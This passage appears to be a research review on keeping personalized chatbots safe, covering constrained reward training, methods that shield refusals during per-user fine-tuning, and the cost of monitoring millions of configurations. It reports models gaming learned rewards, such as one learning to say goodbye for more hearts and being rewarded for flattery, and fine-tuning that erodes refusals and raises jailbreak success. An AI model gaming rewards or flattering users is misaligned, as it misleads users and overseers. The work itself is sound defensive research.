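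Here σ is the same function as in KTO. Suppose a user chooses an unsafe answer A over a safe answer B. The safety term is then positive and already accounts for part of the choice, so training does less to make A more likely. The best policy is the same as for the weighted sum, with no stronger guarantee. Perfectly consistent choices still push the difference in log-ratios toward infinity. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that MODPO also needs separate models of reward and safety. The paper's method, SACPO, uses DPO to train for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

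### A mixture tested on Meta's users

Meta has tried a weighted mixture on a real product, the Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would give an answer a heart emoji, which happened for about one message in 1,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. The feedback was pooled, so all users shared the same reward and the same model, and nothing was trained per user.

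| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Safety violations | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 11.4% | 14.9% | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 12.7% | 14.6% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Safety violations rose by 1.4 points at the lower weight and 1.3 at the higher one. Han and colleagues say both that safety regressed and that the method maintained it. "Regressed" is more accurate, though the rise could partly be noise because it didn't grow with the weight. Helpfulness declined more clearly. The most heavily trained model also learned to say goodbye when there was no reason to, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

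The heart reward sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this hardly helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. However, the safety reward scored only answers to adversarial requests, and the heart reward scored only answers to ordinary ones. Unlike in the formula, the two rewards never applied to the same answer. If a user asked for relationship advice and the model flattered them, the safety reward did not affect the score.

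This gap could matter because hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the heart reward was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they report no test of honesty for the trained models. The modest rise in violations is therefore only weak evidence against the kind of harm that appeared in GPT-4o. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, which would make helpfulness a constraint instead of a term in the sum.

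### Letting training choose the weight

Constrained training sets a limit on harm and, instead of keeping the weight fixed, adjusts it until the model meets the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this idea from robotics-style reinforcement learning to language models. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these comparisons and labels to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

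The goal was to maximize R while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues settled for a rule about the average:

maximize: average R, subject to: average C + d ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve this, they used the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with a changing weight λ, the multiplier:

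average R − λ × (average C + d)

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase this quantity and adjusting λ. If the model exceeds the limit, λ is raised. If the model is within the limit, λ is lowered, but never below zero.

Suppose each unsafe answer in the earlier example has a cost of 1 and the limit is 1%. With λ at 1, the first user's model gives the unsafe answer 13% of the time, so λ rises until it settles at about 1.54, where the rate is 1%. For the user with a gap of 4, it settles at about 3.54. Constrained training can therefore find the right penalty for each user, unlike a fixed weight, but only if each user has a separate multiplier and each user's training includes harmful requests on which to measure the rate.

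Safe RLHF worked well on its original task. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The multiplier can't be credited with all of this improvement, because each round added new preference data, and from the second round researchers also searched for new requests that drew harmful answers. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier.

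The method depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which correctly classified 96%, 85% and 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the three rounds. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as harmless, no value of λ suppresses that answer, and training on a strong personal reward would tend to push the model toward such answers.

#### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

λ and the policy can keep changing in response to each other without settling on a solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple problem in which two values are each updated using the other's last value. They spiral away from the solution, even though the theory guarantees good results for the average over training. That guarantee doesn't cover the model a provider releases, which is the last version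 rather than an average of all the versions. The paper's method updates each value using a prediction of the other's next value, which damps the spiral. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last version then reaches the best policy if training can set the probability of every answer freely, and comes close to it in a real network.

Their framework also suits personalization within fixed bounds. Each user picks weights that add up to one for "soft" goals such as brevity, and the safety limits stay the same whatever the weights. The proof requires every reward to have a maximum size. Under that condition, a user who can only reweight a fixed list of goals can't create an unlimited gap, whereas a reward model freely fitted to one person's choices can.

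The computation required is another obstacle. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. Users could share the cost model, but each would need their own reward model and policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights frozen, estimates the multiplier on a small calibration set, and applies it while the model generates text. Estimating a separate multiplier for each user would take much less computation this way.

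*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the model exceeds the limit. This makes training more stable, but the original problem returns in a personalized system, because some user's gap may be larger than the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model very probably meets its limit. This guards against a lucky test sample, but not against a poorly chosen limit.

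The multiplier can also restrain the personal reward directly. An older method, constrained PPO, raises a reward only until a higher reward stops improving real quality. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), researchers find that point by comparing the reward model with a more trustworthy "gold" model. Nobody has a gold model of Ruth's taste, so a provider would have to guess where to stop.

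### When the average hides a few users

Most of these methods limit the average amount of harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treated this as the standard form of constrained training. For a model with millions of users, the average is the wrong thing to limit. If 2% of users get a harmful answer half the time and the others never do, the average rate is 1%, so the model meets a 1% limit.

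Constrained training can even steer a model toward this outcome. Suppose 98% of users have a gap of 2 in favor of the unsafe answer, 2% have a gap of 4, and the provider uses one multiplier, λ, for all of them. Training raises λ until the average rate of unsafe answers falls to the 1% limit, which happens at about 2.62. The first group then gets the unsafe answer 0.005% of the time and the second group 50% of the time, so almost all of the unsafe answers go to the users whose rewards favor them most. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the users whom the model learned to target were also about 2% of the population.

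Nobody seems to have measured this across users, but Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) found the same flaw, which they call safety compensation, across requests in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The cost model gives very safe answers negative scores, so an answer with a cost of −10 can offset one with a cost of 5. In one of their experiments, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, yet nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the average was within the limit, ordinary constrained training did little to reduce the unsafe answers.

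Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with the larger of C and zero, so safe answers earn no credit. It also lets the penalty weight rise, up to a maximum, but never fall. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after training, as judged first by the cost model and then by GPT-4 on a different set of requests.

| Starting model | Method | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
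|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO did best on both models and by both measures, without making the models less helpful. The cost model's scores favor RePO, because RePO trained on scores from the same model. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, and GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

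The change fixes only part of the problem for personalization. RePO's target of a zero average rules out violations for any user, because the values being averaged can't be negative. But the target can't be reached in practice, and if a provider tolerates a rate of 1%, the violations can again fall on 2% of users. Preventing that requires a limit for each user, or at least for each group of users with similar preferences.

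### Multiplying instead of adding

OpenAI used a different combination in GPT-5. In the method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, one model scores each answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

An answer with zero safety earns zero reward however helpful it is. In a personalized version, h would depend on the user, but this rule would apply to everyone. Gaps in reward would also no longer be unlimited, since no user can score an answer above 1. The reward doesn't eliminate unsafe answers, because the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model. If a refusal earns 0.25 and the unsafe answer earns nothing, a β of 0.2 lowers the unsafe answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.03%. But no personal preference can make an answer with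 zero safety more likely relative to a safe one.

The veto applies only when the safety score is exactly zero. OpenAI reserves that score for severe or definite violations and scores borderline, minor ones between 0 and 1. Suppose a borderline answer has a safety score of 0.3 and a helpfulness score of 1, while a bare refusal has a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.25. Multiplying the scores gives the borderline answer a higher reward (0.3) than the refusal (0.25). In general, a fully helpful answer gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one whenever its safety score is higher than the safe answer's helpfulness score.

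OpenAI reduces this risk by making safe answers more helpful. The helpfulness score h also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safer alternative. If a good redirection scores 0.6, a fully helpful answer needs a safety score above 0.6 to beat it. Personalization could undo this. Ruth dislikes long explanations, so she might effectively give a redirection 0.1. A direct answer with a safety score of only 0.2 would then win. A provider could keep the helpfulness score of refusals and redirections the same for all users, or set the reward to zero for answers below a minimum safety score.

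Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the model trained with the new method was safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes, and about equally safe otherwise. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though its failures tended to be less severe. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the old model's, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

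These are good results, but the example answers and the content policy changed along with the reward, so simply adding the same two scores might have worked as well. The experiments also used one standard of helpfulness for all users, so they don't test what happens when h reflects individual taste. And s measures compliance with content rules, so sycophancy lowers the reward only if h penalizes it.

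### Learning the safety reward from users

All the methods so far assume that the developer supplies the safety reward. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether it could come from users themselves, if they disagree about most things but agree about safety. They assume that each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is −K for any unsafe step and zero for every other step. Their theorem says that if

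K > 2 × L × (largest size of any personal reward),

where L is the number of steps, then a single reward model trained on unlimited choices from all users scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one.

In the proof, the personal rewards of two courses of action over L steps can differ by at most 2 × L × the largest personal reward. If K is greater than that, every user prefers the safe course, and a reward model trained on their unanimous choices learns the same preference. If a chatbot's answer is treated as one step and personal rewards range from −2 to 2, K must exceed 4. The weighted sum also requires a penalty larger than any possible gap, but here the condition applies to users' own preferences, so everyone must dislike unsafe answers more than they like anything else.

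Not all real users consistently favor safe answers. Meta's heart reward learned to give valid refusals lower scores, so its users' reactions didn't consistently favor safety. A few users who prefer unsafe answers won't necessarily make a pooled reward model unsafe, because it ranks answers by how often they win across all users. But a personal reward model trained only on one such user has no other users' choices to outweigh theirs. Lin and Brown's method also became less safe when they flipped some of the users' choices at random.

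A second theorem shows that the learned reward can reflect one group's preferences as well as the shared safety rule. If a group supplies a large enough share of the choices, the reward model reproduces that group's full ranking. With 100 possible courses of action, the required share is 66% if the group ranks at least 50 others between any two that users disagree about, and up to 99% otherwise. Adding such a reward to a new goal therefore adds the majority's preferences along with the safety rule, and the outcome depends heavily on how the two rewards are weighted. In simulated robot tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the weighted sum often produced behavior that was either unsafe or good only at what that group wanted.

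Lin and Brown combine policies instead of rewards. They train several "skills", each a policy that suits one type of user and has learned the shared safety rule. They also train a controller that pursues the new goal only by choosing among these skills. They tested this on a toy language task with one question and three kinds of answers, each with safe and harmful versions. A weighted sum with 25% on the crowd's reward scored 0.94 on the task, but its harm score was 0.22, almost as bad as ignoring safety altogether. The controller scored 0.75 on the task and had a harm score of zero.

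A provider could personalize a chatbot in a similar way, by choosing a policy for each user from a few dozen it has already tested. Ruth would get only the nearest match to her taste. The theory guarantees safety only if every skill is the best possible policy for its type of user. It allows more violations the further the skills fall short of that.

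## Can training updates be kept from damaging safety?

A safety reward does nothing for requests that never come up in training, so an update based on Ruth's everyday questions can still weaken her model's refusals. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting updates during training, correcting adapters afterward, keeping safety in a separate adapter, and intervening while the model writes.

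All four approaches have produced low rates of harmful answers in small open models. But none of the experiments used an adapter trained on one person's conversations. The methods that protect updates also got their best results on training data with unsafe examples deliberately mixed in.

### Updates that don't affect harmful requests

Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Null-space or projection methods allow only weight changes that keep a layer's output exactly the same for the inputs that harmful requests produce.

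Suppose a layer has two inputs, and its one output works as a refusal score. The model refuses when the score is positive, hedges when it is near zero and answers directly when it is negative. The weights are (0, 2). A known harmful request produces the input h = (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Ruth's everyday question produces the input (1, 0), scores zero and gets a hedged answer. She dislikes hedging, so training changes the weights by Δ = (−3, 0). Her question now scores −3, but the harmful request shares some of the first input, and its score falls to −0.2. Projection prevents this by removing the part of the update that acts on h:

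Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · h) h = (−3, 0) + 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.92, 1.44)

| Request | Original score | Plain update | Projected update | Projected update, twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's question (1, 0) | 0 | −3 | −1.92 | −3.84 |
| Known harmful request (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unknown harmful request (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.53 | −0.14 |

The known harmful request's score stays the same however large the update is, and Ruth gets 64% of the change she wanted. The unknown harmful request is only partly protected, and the model complies with it if the update is doubled.

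Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, apply this idea to whole models with a method called GuardSpace:

1. Feed a few hundred harmful prompts to the safety-trained model and record the inputs X that reach each weight matrix W.
2. Find the directions that these inputs never use, and build a matrix P that keeps only those directions, so that PX = 0.
3. Split W into components that matter more or less for harmful prompts. Freeze the important ones and start the adapter from the 128 least important.
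4. Train the adapter BA with P always attached, so that the layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is the frozen part. Since PX = 0, training can't change the layer's output on the recorded inputs.

The table shows results from training on school math problems with 10% unsafe examples mixed in. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier flagged as harmful, and "accuracy" is the percentage of math problems solved.

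| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: ordinary adapter | Harmful: GuardSpace | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: ordinary adapter | Accuracy: GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 49.0 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 77.2 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

GuardSpace prevented nearly all the damage, and its accuracy was at most one point lower than an ordinary adapter's. Training on clean math problems, which is closer to personalization, did less damage to begin with. With the ordinary adapter, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose only to 8.8%, compared with 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with an older method, AsFT.

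Most of the protection comes from the projector P. Without it, the Llama model's rate in the main test was 52.0%, compared with 5.2% when P was kept but the special starting point was removed. The number of recorded prompts matters more than which ones are chosen. The rate was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

The guarantee is probably only approximate in practice. Most of Llama-2-7B's matrices take 4,096 numbers as input, and a few hundred prompts can contain more than 4,096 tokens. The recorded inputs may then use every direction at least slightly, so the method would have to treat rarely used directions as unused. A harmful request that follows Ruth's stored memories also produces different inputs than the same request does alone, so a provider would need to record prompts with memories attached.

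Honesty would be harder to protect this way. The provider would have to record conversations in which users make false claims, but these look much like any other conversation, so blocking changes to how the model responds in them could also block most of the personalization.

A softer alternative is to penalize movement in sensitive directions without forbidding it. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) give an example with two directions, one nine times as sensitive as the other. The penalty for an update (Δ₁, Δ₂) is then 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². They report that their method reduced the loss of safety behavior by up to 50% compared with an ordinary adapter. In a later comparison by another team, however, the method did slightly worse than an ordinary adapter on one model and much worse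 on another.

### Does the protection last through training?

Springer and colleagues' theory of alignment collapse seems to count against projection. In their theory, training curves toward sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. They call projection a snapshot solution, which fails unless the developer keeps recomputing the sensitive directions as the model changes.

Their proof covers training with no restrictions, so it doesn't establish this for GuardSpace. GuardSpace applies its projector at every step, which removes movement toward the protected directions throughout training, not only at the start. In the two-dimensional example, the known request still scored 1.6 after the update doubled. The theory is more worrying for harmful requests unlike the recorded ones, because the model's responses to them can keep changing and the directions that matter for them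 may shift during training.

Neither team has tested this prediction directly. Springer and colleagues' main experiments include no projection method. Zhang and colleagues came closest, measuring how often the model gave harmful answers to a separate set of requests over eight passes through the training data. The rate stayed near its minimum with a fixed projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without one. That is encouraging, but eight passes over the same data is a milder test than months of new conversations.

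Other protections have weakened with more data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo et al.) tested ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect. After full retraining of a Qwen model on 100 harmless examples, ASAM cut the attack success rate from 63.6% to 32.7%. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% without it.

### Correcting the adapter afterward

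A correction applied after training doesn't depend on the path that training took. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the difference between two versions of the shared model:

V = W_aligned − W_base

W_base is a weight matrix before the developer trained the model as an assistant, and W_aligned is the same matrix afterward. CSULoRA finds the main input and output directions of V and splits the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether each part lies inside or outside those input and output directions. It keeps the part that lies inside both and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

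λ = energy of this part / (energy of the part inside both + 0.05 × total energy)

An update's energy is the sum of its squared entries. Suppose 10% of it lies inside both sets of directions, 15% inside only the input directions, 15% inside only the output directions and 60% outside both. The denominator is 10 + 5 = 15, so λ is 15/15 = 1 for each 15% part and 60/15 = 4 for the 60% part. The method halves each 15% part and cuts the 60% part to a fifth of its size. It then rewrites the result as an adapter of the original rank.

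Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, which they added because harmless training alone had damaged safety inconsistently. Training raised the attack success rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the correction cut it to 1.7%. The model's instruction-following score rose from 73.6% to 83.0% with training, then fell to 79.2% after the correction. For Gemma-3-4B-it, the correction cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 1.4% and slightly improved the instruction-following score. Answers counted as safe if they contained typical refusal phrases, so the attack success rates don't measure how harmful the other answers were.

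The calculation is flawed because it ignores the sign of the update. An update equal to −V would undo all of the assistant training, including the refusals, but CSULoRA would leave it nearly unchanged because it lies almost entirely inside the main directions of V. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this update, but it could produce part of it. V also reflects everything the model learned as an assistant besides safety, such as how to format a list. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that V is only a proxy for safety and that their method offers no guarantees.

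CSULoRA did much worse in a later test. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) applied it to adapters for eight professional fields, where it cut the average attack success rate only from 54.1% to 43.6%. They were promoting a rival method, but they gave CSULoRA the kind of model and reference version it requires.

Their explanation comes from training pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the training included safety data. They compared the changes that would turn each unsafe adapter into its safe partner. These changes pointed in almost unrelated directions from one field to another, with an average cosine of 0.028 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). If users differ as much as professional fields do, no single correction will work for all of them.

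Arazzi and colleagues' own method, NeWTral, trains a network on such pairs to produce a different correction for each adapter. It cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 10.5%, and answers to harmless questions stayed about 87% similar to the uncorrected adapter's. Leaving a field out of the network's training raised the attack success rate in that field by only 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points. However, the underlying models had no safety training, so the experiments show that NeWTral can add refusals to an adapter but don't test whether it can restore a shared model's refusals.

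### Keeping safety in a separate adapter

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter only on safety, using about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. The table compares three models with and without the adapter.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Knowledge, MMLU (%) | Open-ended answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 → 7.8 | 70.4 → 69.5 | 7.65 → 7.64 |
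| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 0.5 | 54.5 → 53.5 | 7.43 → 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7 → 7.2 | 56.8 → 53.4 | 6.55 → 6.20 |

When the researchers instead retrained all of Llama's weights on the same examples, successful jailbreaks fell to nearly zero, but the model also became much less useful. Its MMLU score dropped to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

Mou and colleagues attribute the adapter's limited damage to safety to its orthogonality, meaning that it acts on different directions from the original weights. They measured an overlap of less than 0.1 for the adapter and generally more than 0.4 for full retraining. But they compared only the eight strongest of each matrix's thousands of directions. Eight random directions would also have an overlap near zero, so the low overlap is weak evidence for their explanation.

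The experiments also don't include a second adapter for a user's preferences. With both attached, a layer computes Wx + Sx + Ux, where S is the safety adapter and U is Ruth's. If S raises the refusal score of a harmful request by 2 and U lowers it by 3, the score ends up 1 lower than with neither adapter, even though S hasn't changed. Storing the safety adapter separately makes it easy to replace, but doesn't prevent another adapter from canceling its effect.

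### Acting while the model writes

A provider can also leave the weights alone and intervene in each answer, as with the reminder researchers tested to prevent harmful use of memories. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts the words of a request into. They keep the adjustments small enough that each embedding still corresponds to its original word.

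The model first writes an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the method does nothing. Otherwise, it adds random noise to the embeddings several times, has the model answer each noisy version, and estimates which direction raises the score:

g = average of [(score with noise − original score) / μ] × noise

Here μ sets the size of the noise, and the method moves the embeddings a small step in the direction −g. For example, noise that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3 moves the embeddings strongly toward it, while noise that raises the score to 0.9 moves them slightly away. Eight noisy versions per step were enough, and most models needed only one or two steps.

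Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 harmful requests disguised as role-play or other innocent tasks. The adjustment reduced the number of requests with flagged answers from 218 to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 165 to zero for Qwen3-14B, but only from 278 to 59 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Across all the tests, it took an average of 8 to 29 seconds per request, which users would notice.

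The same moderation service guided the method and graded it, so some of the improvement may come from answers that score better without being safer. The researchers also ran 210 harmless requests and found that moderation scores didn't rise, but this doesn't measure whether the answers stayed useful. A provider that already uses a moderation service could just withhold flagged answers, but adjusting the embeddings may give the user a harmless answer instead of none.

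For personalized models, the result for Gemma is the most worrying. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that Gemma's safety training was too weak for a small adjustment to bring out a safe answer. An adapter that has eroded the refusals of Ruth's model might cause the same problem, but they tested only unmodified models. The moderation service also has no category for flattery or false claims.

### What changes with a million users?

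Most of these methods put the expensive work into a step that the provider performs once for the shared model.

| Method | Work done once | Work for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Record harmful prompts and compute the projectors | Train with the projector attached, without safety data |
| CSULoRA | Find the main directions of V | Correct the adapter after each update, without data or training |
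| Separate safety adapter | Train it on about 4,000 examples | Attach it and test the combination |
| Test-time adjustment | None | Generate extra answers whenever the moderation score is too high |

Storage could still be a problem for GuardSpace. Its adapters have rank 128, so they are 16 times as large as rank-8 adapters. The projector needs no extra storage, because the provider can multiply it into the adapter after training.

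The simplest protection is to add safety examples to each user's training, and it has the best evidence for preserving refusals. In Arazzi and colleagues' experiments, adapters trained only on professional material had an average attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% when the training included safety data. Guo and colleagues found that safety examples also work when added afterward. Ten brought attack success back to zero after harmless training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

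A provider could use the same 50 examples for everyone, so collecting them would take almost no effort, but every adapter would need an extra training run. When Guo and colleagues repaired Llama models after 5,000 examples, general test scores mostly stayed level, but one fell by 10.6 points. Those scores don't measure whether a repaired model refuses harmless requests. A hypernetwork skips per-user training, so it has no step for adding the examples.

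Repeated updates have had much less testing. Mou and colleagues trained their safety adapter in three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate for Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and finally 1.5%, with little loss of general ability. This shows that a provider can keep adding safety training, but it doesn't show that refusals survive months of updates from a user. The main GuardSpace and CSULoRA experiments each train on one task and then stop. If training resumed from a corrected adapter, CSULoRA would shrink parts of Ruth's older preferences again at every update. A provider could avoid this by keeping an uncorrected copy for training.

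Merging adapters creates another risk, which testing each one separately would miss. Suppose Ruth wants to combine her own adapter with one for medical writing, and a harmful request has a refusal score of 1.6. If each adapter lowers the score by 1, either one alone leaves it at 0.6, and the model refuses. Together they lower it to −0.4, and the model complies.

None of the main experiments on these four methods involves merging two users' adapters, but GuardSpace's mathematics suggests it would handle merging well. If both adapters use the same projector, neither changes the model's response to the recorded prompts, so their sum doesn't either. This guarantee still wouldn't cover harmful requests unlike the recorded ones.

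### Making the shared training harder to undo

A developer could instead make the original safety training robust enough to survive later updates. Giving the model more refusals to imitate doesn't reliably achieve this. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on about 10,000 extra refusals, which reduced their attack success rates to zero. After adapters were then trained on 5,000 harmless examples, Llama's rate rose to 31.2%, lower than the 44.8% it reached without the extra refusals, but Qwen's rose to 16.7%, higher than the 9.1% it reached without them.

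Teaching a model the reasons for its behavior may work better than teaching it what to say. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice differs from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs or on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

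These results are about whether good behavior carries over to new situations. To find out whether it also survives changes to the weights, a provider would still have to fine-tune such a model on users' data and repeat the tests. The earlier results on models trained to explain their refusals give some reason for optimism, though those models still lost much of their safety.

Even the first problem is far from solved. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This limits what any protection during updates can achieve. If the shared model refuses a dangerous request in plain wording but answers it when it comes up in a conversation about Ruth's garden,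 a perfect projector would preserve both responses.

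## What would monitoring millions of personalized systems require?

A test before release covers one configuration: a model with a set of instructions and perhaps some sample memories. Ruth uses a different configuration, which includes her own stored notes, possibly an adapter, and whatever filters the provider runs. It changes whenever the memory system writes a note, a training run updates the adapter, or the developer replaces the shared model. A good result before release is therefore only indirect evidence about the answers she will get six months later.

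*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety tests of models with memory cover a single task, although one assistant may handle many unrelated tasks over several months. Harmless memories from earlier tasks can affect how safely it handles later ones.

Luo and colleagues name three gaps in research on personalized models. Researchers usually judge safety as if it were the same for every user. They study personalization methods one at a time, although a product may combine several. And their tests can't capture risks that emerge over a long period. On the first gap, Luo and colleagues cite CURATe, a benchmark that checks whether a model takes account of important personal facts from earlier in a conversation. Ten leading models, including some with high harmlessness scores, often failed to do so.

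### The cost of testing everyone

Suppose a provider sends 300 harmful requests to Ruth's configuration and gets 300 safe answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests.

Sending 300 requests to each of a million users' systems produces 300 million responses, and doing so weekly produces 15.6 billion a year. The requests also have to be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions but counts each question only once, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. If the 300 requests are 50 questions in six wordings each, a perfect score may show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

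False alarms are just as much of a problem. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million safe configurations. If another 1,000 had stopped refusing harmful requests and the test caught them all, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Real detectors catch fewer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor that caught 56.2% of deliberately harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate, and accidental damage from harmless training remained hard to judge.

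Raising the number of harmful answers needed to flag a model reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe models pass, and lowering it does the reverse. A sound model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 300 test requests. Flagging every model that gives one would flag about 260,000 of a million such models. Requiring three would cut this to about 3,600, but a model that fails ten times as often, on 1% of requests, would then have a 42% chance of passing.

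Retesting takes few responses by comparison. Sending 300 new requests to each of 10,000 flagged configurations produces 3 million responses, and only about 100 false alarms remain if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. But a judge that misclassifies a damaged model's one-letter replies as harmful will probably make the same error in both tests.

### Testing fewer users, or testing less often

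A provider can cut the cost of testing in several ways, but each misses different problems. The figures below are for one round of testing across a million users, and the second row assumes that 5% of users' systems have changed substantially.

| Plan | Responses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 requests to everyone | 300 million | Failure rates below about 1% |
| 300 requests to users with a large recent change | 15 million | Damage from many small changes |
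| One request to everyone, and a second after a failure | About 1 million | Mild or rare failures |
| 300 requests to each of 3,000 random users | 900,000 | Nearly everyone outside the sample |
| 300 requests to one member of each of 1,000 groups | 300,000 | Differences within a group |

A random sample is good for estimating how common a problem is. If all 3,000 sampled configurations are sound, the provider can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the total are eroded. That could still be 1,000 people out of a million, and the sample doesn't identify them. If only 100 people were affected, there would be a 74% chance that the sample included none of them.

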